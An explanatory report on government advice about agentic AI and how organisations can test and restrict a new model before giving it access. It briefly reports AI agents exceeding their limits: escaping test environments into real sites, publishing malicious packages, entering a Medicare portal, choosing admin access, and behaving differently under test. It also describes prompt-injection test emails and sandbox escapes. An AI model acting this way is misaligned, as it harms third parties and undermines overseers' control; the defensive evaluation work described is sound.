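Britain's NCSC followed the joint guide with a short post of its own, *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI*, on 15 May 2026. The post contains probably the bluntest test in the official advice: an agent "is not ready for deployment" if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions.

A company can check two parts of this test fairly directly, by seeing whether its logs record what the assistant tried to do and whether the assistant can reach systems it doesn't need. It is harder to check whether the company understands the assistant. In the same post, the NCSC calls frontier models notoriously difficult to interpret, and adds that agents' tools make a particular course of action even harder to explain. If the test required a full explanation, no agent built on a frontier model would pass. It makes more sense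 to read it as requiring that somebody can trace what the agent did and predict roughly how it will handle a familiar kind of request.

The NCSC also wants organisations to decide who is responsible for an agent before connecting it to real systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* lists the roles: someone owns the agent, approves its access, monitors its behaviour, reviews incidents and can stop it. The post adds that these people need both the power and the incentive to intervene. For example, a customer service manager whose bonus depends on quick replies may be reluctant to switch the assistant off, even with the formal authority to do so.

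On 4 August, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called recent incidents "a serious reminder of the risks AI capabilities pose", according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*. He referred to unsanctioned actions and, in some cases, human-like deception on the open internet. He asked for real-time oversight, strong safeguards from the outset and clear plans for responding to the unexpected, because detection after an incident would not be enough.

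AISI's July test illustrates Whitehouse's point well, though Whitehouse did not discuss individual cases. AISI contained its agents soon after noticing their behaviour, but they had already acted against people outside the test.

The NCSC issued practical instructions on 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that these are interim and will eventually be replaced by formal guidance. According to *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the British chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, the NCSC wrote them for people who build the environments in which agents operate, in large and small organisations and the public sector.

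The NCSC advises organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept before choosing controls. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that they should also write down what is inside and outside the agent's scope, including red lines it must not cross. They should tell the agent when to stop and ask, but should not rely on prompts alone.

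A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the harness may compress the earlier part and lose an important constraint. For example, an assistant that has worked through 400 emails might no longer have the sentence telling it not to issue refunds. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions, but a harness that can't issue refunds is safer.

The NCSC says agents should always run in a sandbox. Where possible, the sandbox should block all network connections except those on an approved list. If the agent needs wider internet access, a proxy can hold unusual requests until a person approves them. The agency describes four increasing levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no external access with a locally hosted model. It describes a similar scale for computing, from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one with dedicated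 hardware.

A company that wants the newest model will often be unable to use the strongest network isolation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models run on computers outside the customer's control, so an agent that uses one needs at least that outside connection. The strongest isolation is available mainly to organisations willing to use an open-weight model, and even they would have to allow a connection for the agent to answer email. Most offices can therefore realistically only limit how many connections they approve.

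Several other recommendations match failures in the Hugging Face attack. The NCSC tells organisations to consider services an agent can reach indirectly, which is how OpenAI's agents reached the internet, and warns that agents may find weaknesses in the sandbox. It also encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for victims and other outsiders to attribute, for example by using internet addresses that a third party can look up.

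The NCSC also suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people are watching, and extending them to nights and weekends after the controls have proved effective. Organisations should always be able to "pull the plug", which may mean cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model as well as stopping its program. A company that buys its assistant as an online service can't do all of this itself, so it should find out before an emergency which steps it can take and which only the vendor can.

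### Australia's notices after each incident

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was the first agency to respond to the Hugging Face attack. In a notice of 24 July, three days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, it stressed that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off and that the test did not reflect normal deployment. It still drew the general lesson that organisations should not assume agents "will always behave as intended".

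Most of the notice applies the joint guide to the new case. ASD recommends minimum permissions, human approval for high-impact actions, continuous monitoring, isolation, and checks on third-party tools before deployment. It says autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature. Despite the attack, ASD encourages organisations to keep adopting AI and describes agents as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders.

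On 11 August, ASD published its notice about the gym-booking assistant. The notice also warned providers of online services that agents might exploit vulnerabilities quickly and on a large scale. ASD asked them to scan their software for such flaws and to authenticate users properly. It did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare statistics portal five weeks earlier. OpenAI found that intrusion the same day the notice was published.

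This advice matters because the person harmed at the gym was another customer, who had not chosen to use an agent. A booking system that stopped customers from changing each other's places would have prevented the harm, as might better instructions to the assistant. ASD also told individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to supervise them, particularly when the agents deal with third-party services or other users. A company with an online booking page should probably assume that some of its customers will ignore this advice.

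The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and the Australian Institute of Company Directors released separate guidance for company boards on 5 August, according to the advisory firm Sibenco. Sibenco itself interprets the incidents as showing that instructions and model-level safeguards are not enough on their own. ASD has also published an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, which uses the research term "misalignment" in its title and offers mitigation advice and guidance on secure AI practices.

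In an update on harnesses, the Australian Signals Directorate explains that "the engineered system, not the model alone" delivers capability. The update covers cybersecurity work, such as finding vulnerabilities and building exploits, but the point applies to any office. An office that requires a new security review only when the model's name changes would miss the capabilities that a new memory or planning tool adds.

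On 12 November, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published *Securing AI testing environments* for organisations that test AI agents' cyber capabilities or prepare agents for cyber defence, especially when the agents have reduced safeguards or can access credentials and networks. ASD recommends preparing a threat model of how the agent could misuse its tools, using credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and rehearsing emergency shutdowns. Like the NCSC, it warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

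Such tests need this care even when they are outsourced. Sibenco notes that the Anthropic and Meta incidents, and one of OpenAI's, all arose in environments belonging to the same outside testing firm, Irregular. But ASD's document explicitly excludes production environments, and few companies that buy an email assistant will test how well it hacks. For them, the document is mostly a reminder that a trial with real passwords and a live connection can cause damage.

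### Ireland, New Zealand and international standards

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has addressed public bodies in particular. Its *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) describes agents as an emerging and specific area of risk because they hold elevated credentials and can act at scale. Its immediate priorities are more basic than anything in the British sandboxing advice. It recommends that public bodies set policies for AI, including tools that staff already use informally, and identify which important assets are at risk. This is a sensible start, since a security team can't restrict an assistant it doesn't know about.

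New Zealand signed the joint guide, but its own later guidance deals mainly with vulnerabilities that AI helps people find. NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI* does tell organisations that use AI to find vulnerabilities to limit the AI's access to what it needs, and to consider their legal and contractual obligations.

Technical standards provide some of the common ground beyond these countries. The NCSC's May post refers organisations to ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI systems, including agents. The joint guide's reading list includes work on a software bill of materials for AI by the G7, whose members include Germany, France and Japan. A software bill of materials lists a product's components. It could help a buyer find out which third-party components come with an assistant, though it would give little information about how the assistant behaves.

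### Advice about attackers points the other way, up to a point

The 22 June statement by the leaders of the Five Eyes agencies and the NCSC's advice of 24 November were both mainly about attackers who use AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes the NCSC's advice, which covers cheap automated attack tools. Such advice creates pressure to adopt AI quickly.

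Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders who imitate attackers' use of agents risk breaking their own systems. The NCSC doesn't recommend copying attackers' speed, even for defence. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the agency has proposed a way to estimate how risky a defensive action is, so that teams can automate the safest actions first, often those in which the agent advises a person without changing anything itself.

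Chismon also says that researchers still need to find out how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low risk. This is a problem for the joint guide, which restricts agents to low-risk tasks but leaves each organisation to decide which tasks those are. For example, updating a customer's address may look harmless, but someone could use the new address to redirect an expensive order. A company should therefore classify a task by what could happen if the agent gets it wrong, and the joint guide supports this when it recommends rating actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

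### Where the agencies agree

The main documents on organisations' own agents are easiest to compare side by side.

| Date in 2026 | Agency | Document | Main audience | Distinctive advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Australian Signals Directorate and five partners | Joint guide | Developers, vendors and operators | Low-risk tasks only; containment before efficiency |
| 15 May | NCSC | Post on careful adoption | Anyone designing or using agents | Do not deploy what you cannot understand, monitor or contain |
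| 24 July | Australian Signals Directorate | Notice after the Hugging Face attack | Businesses and government | Increase autonomy only as assurance matures |
| 4 August | NCSC, quoted by UK Defence Journal | Statement by Ollie Whitehouse | General | Oversight in real time, plans for the unexpected |
| 11 August | ASD | Notice after the gym booking | Individuals, businesses and government | Online services should prepare for other people's agents |
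| 20 August | NCSC, reported by Turner | Interim advice | Builders of agents' environments | Sandboxes, blocked networks and an emergency stop |
| 12 November | Australian Signals Directorate | Guidance on test environments | Leaders who authorise cyber tests | Revocable credentials, rehearsed shutdowns |

The agencies broadly agree that organisations should start small, give agents the least access they need, keep people in charge of consequential actions and monitor what agents do. They also want organisations to do this within their existing cybersecurity programmes. The agencies wrote the joint guide together, and ASD and the NCSC later built on it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent investigations with the same result would be. But much of the advice, such as limiting access, comes from long experience with ordinary computer systems and doesn't depend on any new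 theory of how AI behaves.

The agencies differ more on how far an organisation may eventually extend its use of agents. The joint guide's introduction limits them to low-risk, non-sensitive work. In July, ASD described such work as a starting point, and in August the NCSC let organisations set agents' autonomy according to their own tolerance for risk, with stronger controls for higher-risk uses. This could reflect different intended readers or a recognition that companies were already using agents for riskier work. Either way, an organisation can't cite the later advice as permission to skip the low-risk stage.

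The sources also differ in how much they emphasise people and technical barriers. ICAEW's summary of AISI's report on its July test gives human vigilance more weight than technical barriers for more capable agents. A human maintainer had caught the malicious code. The NCSC wants both human oversight and technical controls, and the joint guide warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Using both seems safer for an office, because an employee can judge one unusual refund well but is unlikely to read the 300th routine reply of the day with the same care.

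### How much evaluation is enough?

The agencies describe evaluation as continuous, and ASD says to grant more autonomy only once confidence has grown. However, the joint guide, the NCSC's May post and ASD's July and August notices don't set a required number of tests, a maximum failure rate or a minimum trial period. A company could therefore claim to have followed the advice whether it widened its assistant's access after two weeks or after a year.

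Agencies have good reason to be vague about how much testing is enough. A failure rate that is acceptable for drafting replies would be too high for paying invoices, and results depend on the harness as well as the model. Agencies that consider reliable validation nearly impossible would also contradict themselves by calling 500 successful runs sufficient. They have instead relied mainly on containment, which limits the harm even when the evaluation was wrong.

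Companies still need to evaluate a model even if they contain it. The NCSC's warning about sandbox escape means that a barrier strong enough for one model may fail against a more capable successor. A company has to know something about a new model's capabilities before it can judge whether its existing restrictions will hold.

### Does any of the advice bind anyone?

The joint guide creates no legal duties. The agencies say that the material is general and not legal advice, and that they accept no liability for losses from relying on it. ASD words its notices as recommendations and encouragement. The NCSC's August advice is interim. Ireland's agency says that public bodies "should" treat its assessment as a baseline.

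Organisations are therefore still governed by existing laws. A company that would have to report a data leak if an employee emailed the data out can't expect an exemption because an agent sent the email. The NCSC similarly says that people remain accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, its access and safeguards, and the consequences.

Binding rules may follow for some organisations. ICAEW reported on 26 August that Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was at committee stage in the House of Lords. The bill updates the rules for operators of essential services and brings their critical suppliers under regulation. After the Medicare case became public, the British government said it would consider strengthening the bill to deal with AI systems that evade human oversight, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. It also planned to examine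 how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. Australia's rapid review had also produced a recommendation on mandatory incident reporting. Such rules would probably specify what hospitals and utilities must report or protect more than how long they should test a new model, and they might not cover a small company with an email assistant.

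## How can an organisation evaluate a new model before relying on it?

The agencies want organisations to keep evaluating their agents, but leave them to decide how to do it and when to stop. A company can do much of the evaluation with its own emails, a copy of its systems and some arithmetic. It has less to find out than a developer does, because it only needs to know how often the model will go wrong at one job, with one set of tools, and how much damage it could do.

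### Define the task and the worst credible outcome

Before any testing, the organisation should write down what the assistant will do and the worst thing that could plausibly happen. For example, an office might use the assistant to answer routine questions and change delivery addresses, and the worst outcome might be that the assistant sends the customer list to a stranger.

The worst outcome depends more on what the assistant can access than on its intended purpose. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Britain's NCSC wants organisations to examine an agent's prompts, tools, networks and accessible services for possible harm. The agency also counts every digital key and logged-in session as part of the agent's "blast radius". If the assistant uses an employee's login that opens the payroll folder, the worst outcome includes a payroll leak, even though the assistant isn't meant to handle payroll.

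The company should also set its pass marks at this stage, because a team that has seen the results will be tempted to call them good enough. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which includes a checklist for organisations, recommends separate criteria for correctness, safety and compliance. It also recommends deciding which of the agent's decisions a person must review beforehand, which a person can review afterwards, and which need no review.

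### Read the system card for tests that resemble the task

For an email assistant, the useful parts of a system card are the tests of prompt injection through tools, unintended actions in workplace software, and honesty about unfinished work. The company should check whether the developer tested the same version of the model it will buy, and whether safeguards were on. A bad result on a similar task is a stronger reason to write test cases for that behaviour than a good result is to leave them out.

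General benchmark scores deserve even less weight. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why they can mislead buyers. It treats an AI system as reliable at some points across a range of tasks and less reliable in the gaps between them. A benchmark counts each gap equally, but a worker's task is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one, just as a passenger who turns up at random is more likely to arrive during a long wait between buses. If the reliable points are scattered at random, a system has to score twice the break-even level on the benchmark before workers benefit from relying on it blindly. The result is theoretical and the factor of two shouldn't be taken literally, but it is a good argument for testing a system on the company's own work.

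### Build test cases from the organisation's own work

The simplest source of test cases is the messages the organisation received last quarter. OpenAI does something similar when it replays past conversations with a new model, as it did with its employees' coding tasks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this method predicts behaviour after release, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Across all kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time. One of OpenAI's usual tests, which covers only disallowed content and uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time.

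The method was much less reliable at predicting exact rates. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would show a kind of cheating OpenAI calls calculator hacking 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, it was also no more accurate than assuming GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product, especially in how tools responded. They estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. An office that tests the model in a chat window and then deploys it with access to a database and the ability to send messages should expect the same problem.

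The office needs two sets of emails, one to estimate the assistant's success rate and one to find its failures early. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), which studies how to choose test tasks on a limited budget, treats these as separate objectives for evaluating an agent. A random sample of ordinary emails suits the first, but most of them will be easy. A collection of angry, ambiguous and badly written emails will expose faults sooner, but will make the assistant look worse than it would be in normal use. If the office mixes the two sets, it can't interpret the resulting success rate.

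The organisation should replace names, addresses and account numbers before the test, since everything a hosted model reads goes to its developer. The replacements should look real and stay consistent within a conversation. An inbox of messages from "Test Customer 7" would be an obvious clue that the model is in a test, and would make the database lookups unrealistically easy. Typing errors are also worth keeping.

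### Run it with its real harness, in an isolated copy

The test should use the harness the company will deploy, with the same instructions, tools and memory settings, because capability comes from the whole engineered system, as the Australian Signals Directorate points out. Everything the harness connects to should be a copy. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to reproduce the agent's production set-up with separate memory, tool connections and permission boundaries, and to create credentials that work only in the test.

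For the email assistant, this means a second mailbox, a database of fake records, and a mail server that stores outgoing messages without delivering them. A company with programmers can start from existing software such as the UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists the restrictions its security testers consider essential for coding agents. The sandbox should block connections to arbitrary websites and prevent the agent from writing files outside its workspace or changing configuration files anywhere. The last restriction matters because programs outside the sandbox often read configuration files and act on them, so an agent that edits one may cause a program to do something the agent couldn't do itself. NVIDIA also recommends using a full virtual machine, letting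 the agent use secrets without seeing them, and regularly clearing out what accumulates in the sandbox.

### How a test leaks into live systems

The sandbox also needs testing, because several of this year's incidents began in environments believed to be sealed. In an exercise an outside firm ran for OpenAI, the fictional target had the same name as a real internet domain. The environment was supposed to be offline but wasn't, so the model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model solved a practice challenge by publishing a malicious package in a public software library, and real computers downloaded and ran it. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes both cases.

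An office can avoid the name collision by using addresses that the internet's naming rules reserve for testing, such as those ending in ".test". A test is more likely to affect real systems through an ordinary mistake. Somebody might copy the harness into the test environment and forget that its settings file contains the live mail password. The test database might also still hold real email addresses, so that 300 customers receive an apology for a delay that never happened.

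Leaks can also pass through software nobody considered part of the test. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, a commentary from a security company, mentions seven cases in which the company's researchers got out of sandboxes around popular coding tools. They did this through trusted programs outside the sandbox that acted on the restricted agent's output. In the office, the equivalent might be an accounting program that imports any spreadsheet in a shared folder at midnight, including one the test assistant put there.

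Before starting the assistant, someone should use the test machine to try to open an outside website, log in to the live database and send an email to their own phone. Each attempt should fail. If the model runs on the developer's computers, only the connection to it has to stay open. Someone should then watch outgoing traffic while the test runs, since a warning in the logs is of little use if nobody reads it for months. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* mentions a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia on 18 July, which went undetected for 72 days.

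Tests in complete isolation may miss behaviour that appears only when an agent has a real connection. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* describes a proposal to test in levels, starting with simulated networks and made-up targets, then moving to monitored environments with approved destinations and decoy data. Contact with outside systems would be exceptional and need human approval. Few offices would have a reason to go beyond the second level, since customers who write in have not agreed to be part of a test.

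### Attack it

A tester should write hostile emails, because ordinary ones won't show how the assistant handles them. The body, the signature and an attachment should each contain instructions to forward messages, change a supplier's bank details or reveal another customer's order. When an attempt fails, the tester should change it and try again, as an attacker would.

The SC Media commentary recommends testing two further situations, a blocked task and a tool that stops working. A tester can easily create them by locking a record the assistant needs or disconnecting the database halfway through a refund, then check whether the assistant reports the problem or looks for a way round it. These tests matter because blocked and impossible tasks preceded several of the incidents described earlier.

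For each attack, the tester should record separately whether the model attempted the forbidden action and whether the software stopped it. If the model attempted the action and the software blocked it, the organisation knows it depends entirely on that block. If the model refused, nobody has tested the block, and the tester should trigger the action directly to check whether the software stops it.

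Much of what goes wrong is easy to find. NVIDIA's testers repeatedly found the same weaknesses in the agents they exploited: tools that could run any code, unrestricted outgoing connections, passwords in plain text, and no control over who could use the agent. Some agents held one employee's credentials but took requests from anyone on the company's internal network. An ordinary IT administrator could check for all of these weaknesses in an afternoon.

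A company with several agents has to test them together as well as separately. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *When AI agents interact* advises evaluating interacting agents as one system, and AWS suggests testing the connection between each pair of agents before testing the whole chain. An assistant that drafts refunds and another that approves them may each pass alone but together approve every refund, because each relies on the other to check.

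### Score the actions as well as the answers

A tester who checked only whether the gym-booking assistant got its user a place in the class would have passed it and missed the customer it removed from the waiting list. For each case, the office should compare the database before and after the run. If the customer asked for a new address, the record should contain the new address and no other change. The tester should also check which records the assistant opened, what it sent, and what it tried and failed to do.

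The tester should take this from the database's own log, not from the assistant's summary. Someone may have to turn that log on first. In the TechRadar commentary, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends keeping such logs where the agent can't alter them.

Reading 300 results at three minutes each takes 15 hours, so an organisation will probably want another model to mark them. This can work if people check a random sample of its marks, including results it passed. If they check only the failures it reports, they will miss failures it can't recognise.

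### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the assistant handles 300 randomly chosen emails without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1%. At any higher failure rate, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. For *n* runs without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

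With a 1% bound on the failure rate, a model could pass this test and still fail about 20 times a week in an office that gets 2,000 emails a week. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The test is even weaker for rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs would happen about twice a week in use, but 300 test runs have about a 74% chance (0.999^300) of missing it.

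| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a week, at 2,000 emails | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 | 97% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 59 | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 5% |

One failure in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, which may still be acceptable if the failure was mild. The team's response to the failure matters more. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and the team rewrites the assistant's instructions ten times without making any real difference, testing each version on 300 fresh emails. There is about a 40% chance that at least one version will have no failures. If the team reports only that version, the 95% bound is no longer valid. The usual remedy is to set some cases aside, choose the final version without them, and then test that version on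 them once.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that the test emails resemble the real ones. If the office runs 30 different emails ten times each, it has 300 runs but only 30 chances to find a failure that depends on what the email says. The bound is then closer to 9.5% than to 1%. Test emails from a quiet February may also differ from the emails the office receives in December.

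Attackers break both assumptions, because an attacker who finds a weakness that affects 1 in 1,000 ordinary emails can send the triggering email every time. Evaluation awareness causes a different problem. If the model behaves better when its input looks like a test, more runs only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests. The bound therefore applies only to accidental errors on ordinary work, and only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

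### When to stop looking for new kinds of failure

A company can often deal with a failure it knows about, for instance by removing a permission, so it may worry more about kinds of failure it has never seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for deciding when to stop looking for them. After each session, the tester records whether it contained a failure and, if so, whether that kind of failure is new. The method then calculates an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain another new kind. A naturalist can estimate the chance that the next animal will belong to an unrecorded species in much the same way.

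The bound remains valid however often the team checks it, so they can stop testing as soon as the bound is low enough. This is an advantage over the 300-run calculation, which requires the team to fix the number of runs in advance.

Li and colleagues, however, tried the method on records of real coding agents, in which another model had found 538 kinds of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to show, with 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. An email assistant has a narrower job and would probably need fewer sessions, but most offices would want that chance to be much lower than 10%.

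The method also allows cheap marking by an AI judge. One variant needed 8,943 sessions, but people had to check only 896. At three minutes a check, this saves about 107 hours of reading but requires 5,898 extra runs. If staff time costs £30 an hour, the variant is cheaper as long as each extra run costs less than about 55p.

### Compare it with the model already in use

A failure rate of 5% is hard to judge on its own. The office can usually learn more by testing whether the new model does the job better than the old one. It should give both models the same emails, because otherwise one might get a harder batch.

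Suppose both models handle the same 268 of 300 emails correctly and fail on the same eight. Of the other 24, the old model alone fails on 18 and the new one alone on six. Only these 24 help show which model is better, because the results match on the rest. If the models were equally good, each of these 24 failures would be equally likely to come from either model. A split at least as uneven as 18 to six would then occur about 2% of the time, so the new model is probably better.

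Somebody should still read the six emails that only the new model got wrong, because staff have learned to check the old model's work where it tends to fail but have no such habits for the new one. If four of the six involve refunds, the office may want to upgrade for everything except refunds. Running the old model a second time on the same emails would also help. If its answers differ from the first run on 15 emails, a difference of that size between the two models would mean little.

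The old model can also help to check the test itself, because the office already knows roughly how often that model fails in real use. If it fails on 8% of real emails but only 2% in the sandbox, the sandbox is too easy, and the new model's sandbox results are probably too good as well. Williams and colleagues used this kind of comparison to find out where their errors came from.

Models with similar accuracy can need different amounts of supervision. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a method from the AI company Scale AI for finding the cheapest arrangement of agent and human reviewers that meets a chosen standard. The researchers tested 16 systems on 750 cases in which an agent had to answer a question about a patient's medical record and state its confidence. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To meet a target of 76% with human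 help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%.

The method depends on how well the system identifies the cases it is likely to get wrong. At 2,000 emails a week, the same shares would mean reading 784 emails for one model and 592 for the other. At two minutes each, that is a difference of more than six hours a week between two models that a leaderboard would show as practically tied. The result comes from a single kind of medical audit, so the exact shares won't carry over to an office. But the office can make the same comparison by recording which emails each assistant flagged for help and how many of its unflagged answers were wrong. Chatrath and colleagues also fix the review rule before testing it on cases that weren't used to choose it, and an office should do the same.

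### Treat rare severe failures differently from common mild ones

An average score combines very different kinds of failure. Suppose an office's assistant answers 2,000 emails a week. If 5% of its replies are clumsy and each costs £2 to correct, the office spends £200 a week on corrections. If the assistant also sends the customer list to a stranger once in 100,000 emails, at a cost of £100,000, the office would expect this about once a year, at an average cost of around £2,000 a week.

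Sampling works well for the clumsy replies but is nearly useless for the leak, because showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a leak, or almost three years of the office's email. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, which counts kinds of failure without considering how much harm each does. Chatrath and colleagues allow a company to cap the worst losses, for example the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, but someone still has to estimate those losses, and the cases that cause them may never have appeared in the test.

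For severe failures, it makes more sense to write test cases designed to provoke them and to treat a single occurrence as a failed test, whatever the average. The company should then test the barrier that prevents the failure instead of the model. For example, an administrator can confirm in a few minutes that the assistant's database account has no permission to export the customer list. Unless the barrier has a flaw, the result holds for every email, because access control is ordinary software and does not depend on how a customer words a complaint. If no barrier exists and the company can't build one, no realistic number of test runs without a failure would justify the risk.

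### Record a decision, and repeat the test after changes

The evaluation record can fit on a page. It should list the exact model version, the harness settings, the tools and permissions, the test cases and results, and the person who accepted the remaining risk. It should also state which job the decision covers, so that nobody later cites a test of drafting replies as approval for paying invoices.

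If an outside firm did the testing, the company should get the same details from it. The first SC Media commentary suggests asking the firm whether it could identify which customers' runs had used a faulty set-up if it discovered the fault three months later. This question has practical relevance because Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to the same underlying issue in a single test scenario.

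Any change to the model, tools or permissions can invalidate the result. NCSC-IE's *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers Irish public bodies, warns that vulnerabilities can emerge after deployment as models are updated and process new data. The agency's survey found that few responding organisations had monitoring designed for AI. A simpler substitute is to keep about 30 test cases, including every past failure, and run them weekly. This won't detect a small change in the failure rate, but it may reveal that the provider has replaced the model. A known replacement, a new plug-in or a wider permission calls for repeating the full test, including some emails the team has not used before.

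### What a small organisation can do in a day

A company with five employees and no security team can do a smaller version of this evaluation in a day. In the morning, it writes down the task and the worst outcome, reads the relevant pages of the system card, and collects 50 recent emails, replacing the personal details. In the afternoon, it switches off sending, connects the assistant to a dummy customer list, and gives it the 50 emails, ten hostile ones, and a task it is blocked from completing. It then checks what the assistant did. If the software has no way to switch off sending or use a dummy list, that is also useful to know before relying on it.

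Fifty clean runs put an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate. For a company with 100 emails a week, that could mean up to six failures, which one person can catch by reading every draft before it goes out. The day's testing therefore justifies using the assistant for drafts, but not letting it handle the mailbox unsupervised.

The company can also ask the vendor the security questions listed in an appendix to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026). If it wants to hire a firm to run tests, a new accreditation from CREST, a nonprofit body for the security industry, may help it choose one. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that CREST assesses providers' ability to test systems built on language models. Accreditation is evidence of a tester's competence, but it doesn't guarantee that the tester will find the problems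 that matter to the company.

It has to take the rest on trust. It can't tell whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, whether the vendor keeps each customer's data separate, or whether the developer's safeguards work as described. It also can't measure any failure much rarer than one in 20. A large bank can reduce some of this uncertainty with more staff and a stronger contract, but it too would depend on the developer for much of what it knows about the model's training.

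## How much access should a new model get, and when?

Testing can't show everything a new model will do, so an organisation will discover some of the model's behaviour only after giving it real work. The damage this behaviour can do depends on the access the model has by then. For example, an agent that can only read invoices may misread one, but it can't pay the wrong supplier.

Suppose a company receives about 40 small invoices a day and wants an agent to pay them. Each payment can be up to £500, and the agent can make 40 an hour, far more than a clerk could. Then the agent starts sending money to the wrong account, perhaps because somebody hid an instruction in an invoice, and nobody notices for three hours. The company could lose £500 × 40 × 3, or £60,000.

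If the bank refuses to send more than £5,000 a day from the agent's account, the loss that day stops at £5,000, after ten payments or 15 minutes. The cap works regardless of why the agent went wrong, so it is especially useful with a model nobody has studied for long.

Detection still matters, because a thief who stays under the daily cap can steal again the next day. OpenAI took 54 days to discover its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal, and over that period a £5,000 daily cap would allow losses of £270,000. A cap that resets at midnight also allows £10,000 to be lost overnight, with £5,000 on each side of the reset.

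The same figures help the company decide whether the agent should make payments at all. If a clerk paid £30 an hour takes a minute to check each prepared payment, checking 40 a day costs £20. Letting the agent pay without these checks would save that £20, but a single £5,000 loss would cancel 250 days of savings, about a working year. A £60,000 loss would cancel 12 working years of savings. No realistic trial could show that a loss that large happens less than once in 12 years, so without the cap the company would have no way to check that the savings outweigh the losses.

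### Limits outside the model

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. The invoice agent needs to read invoices and purchase orders and to create payments to suppliers already on file, but it doesn't need to edit a supplier's bank details or open the payroll. But accounting software may offer only a few ready-made roles, and a busy administrator will pick one that stops the permission errors, even if it grants more access than the agent needs.

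Agents can also choose more access than a task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check caught the mismatch. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports tests of eleven models, most of which sometimes used a more powerful tool when a weaker one was enough. They did so considerably more often after a tool had failed. A company therefore shouldn't give an agent a powerful tool for emergencies and trust the agent not to use it at other times.

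Narrow permissions can also combine to allow something nobody intended. An agent that can read supplier contracts and email suppliers can send one supplier another's prices. Software practitioners who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the workspace they were given but did more than they were asked. An administrator who reviews permissions one at a time will miss such combinations, so it helps to ask what a thief could do with all the permissions together.

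The agent should have its own account instead of borrowing the clerk's. The company can then restrict the agent without restricting the clerk, tell their actions apart in the records, and shut off one account while the other keeps working. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further in the joint guide and recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. A separate account helps less if an administrator copies the clerk's rights into it to save time, or if the agent finds somebody else's password in a shared folder and uses it.

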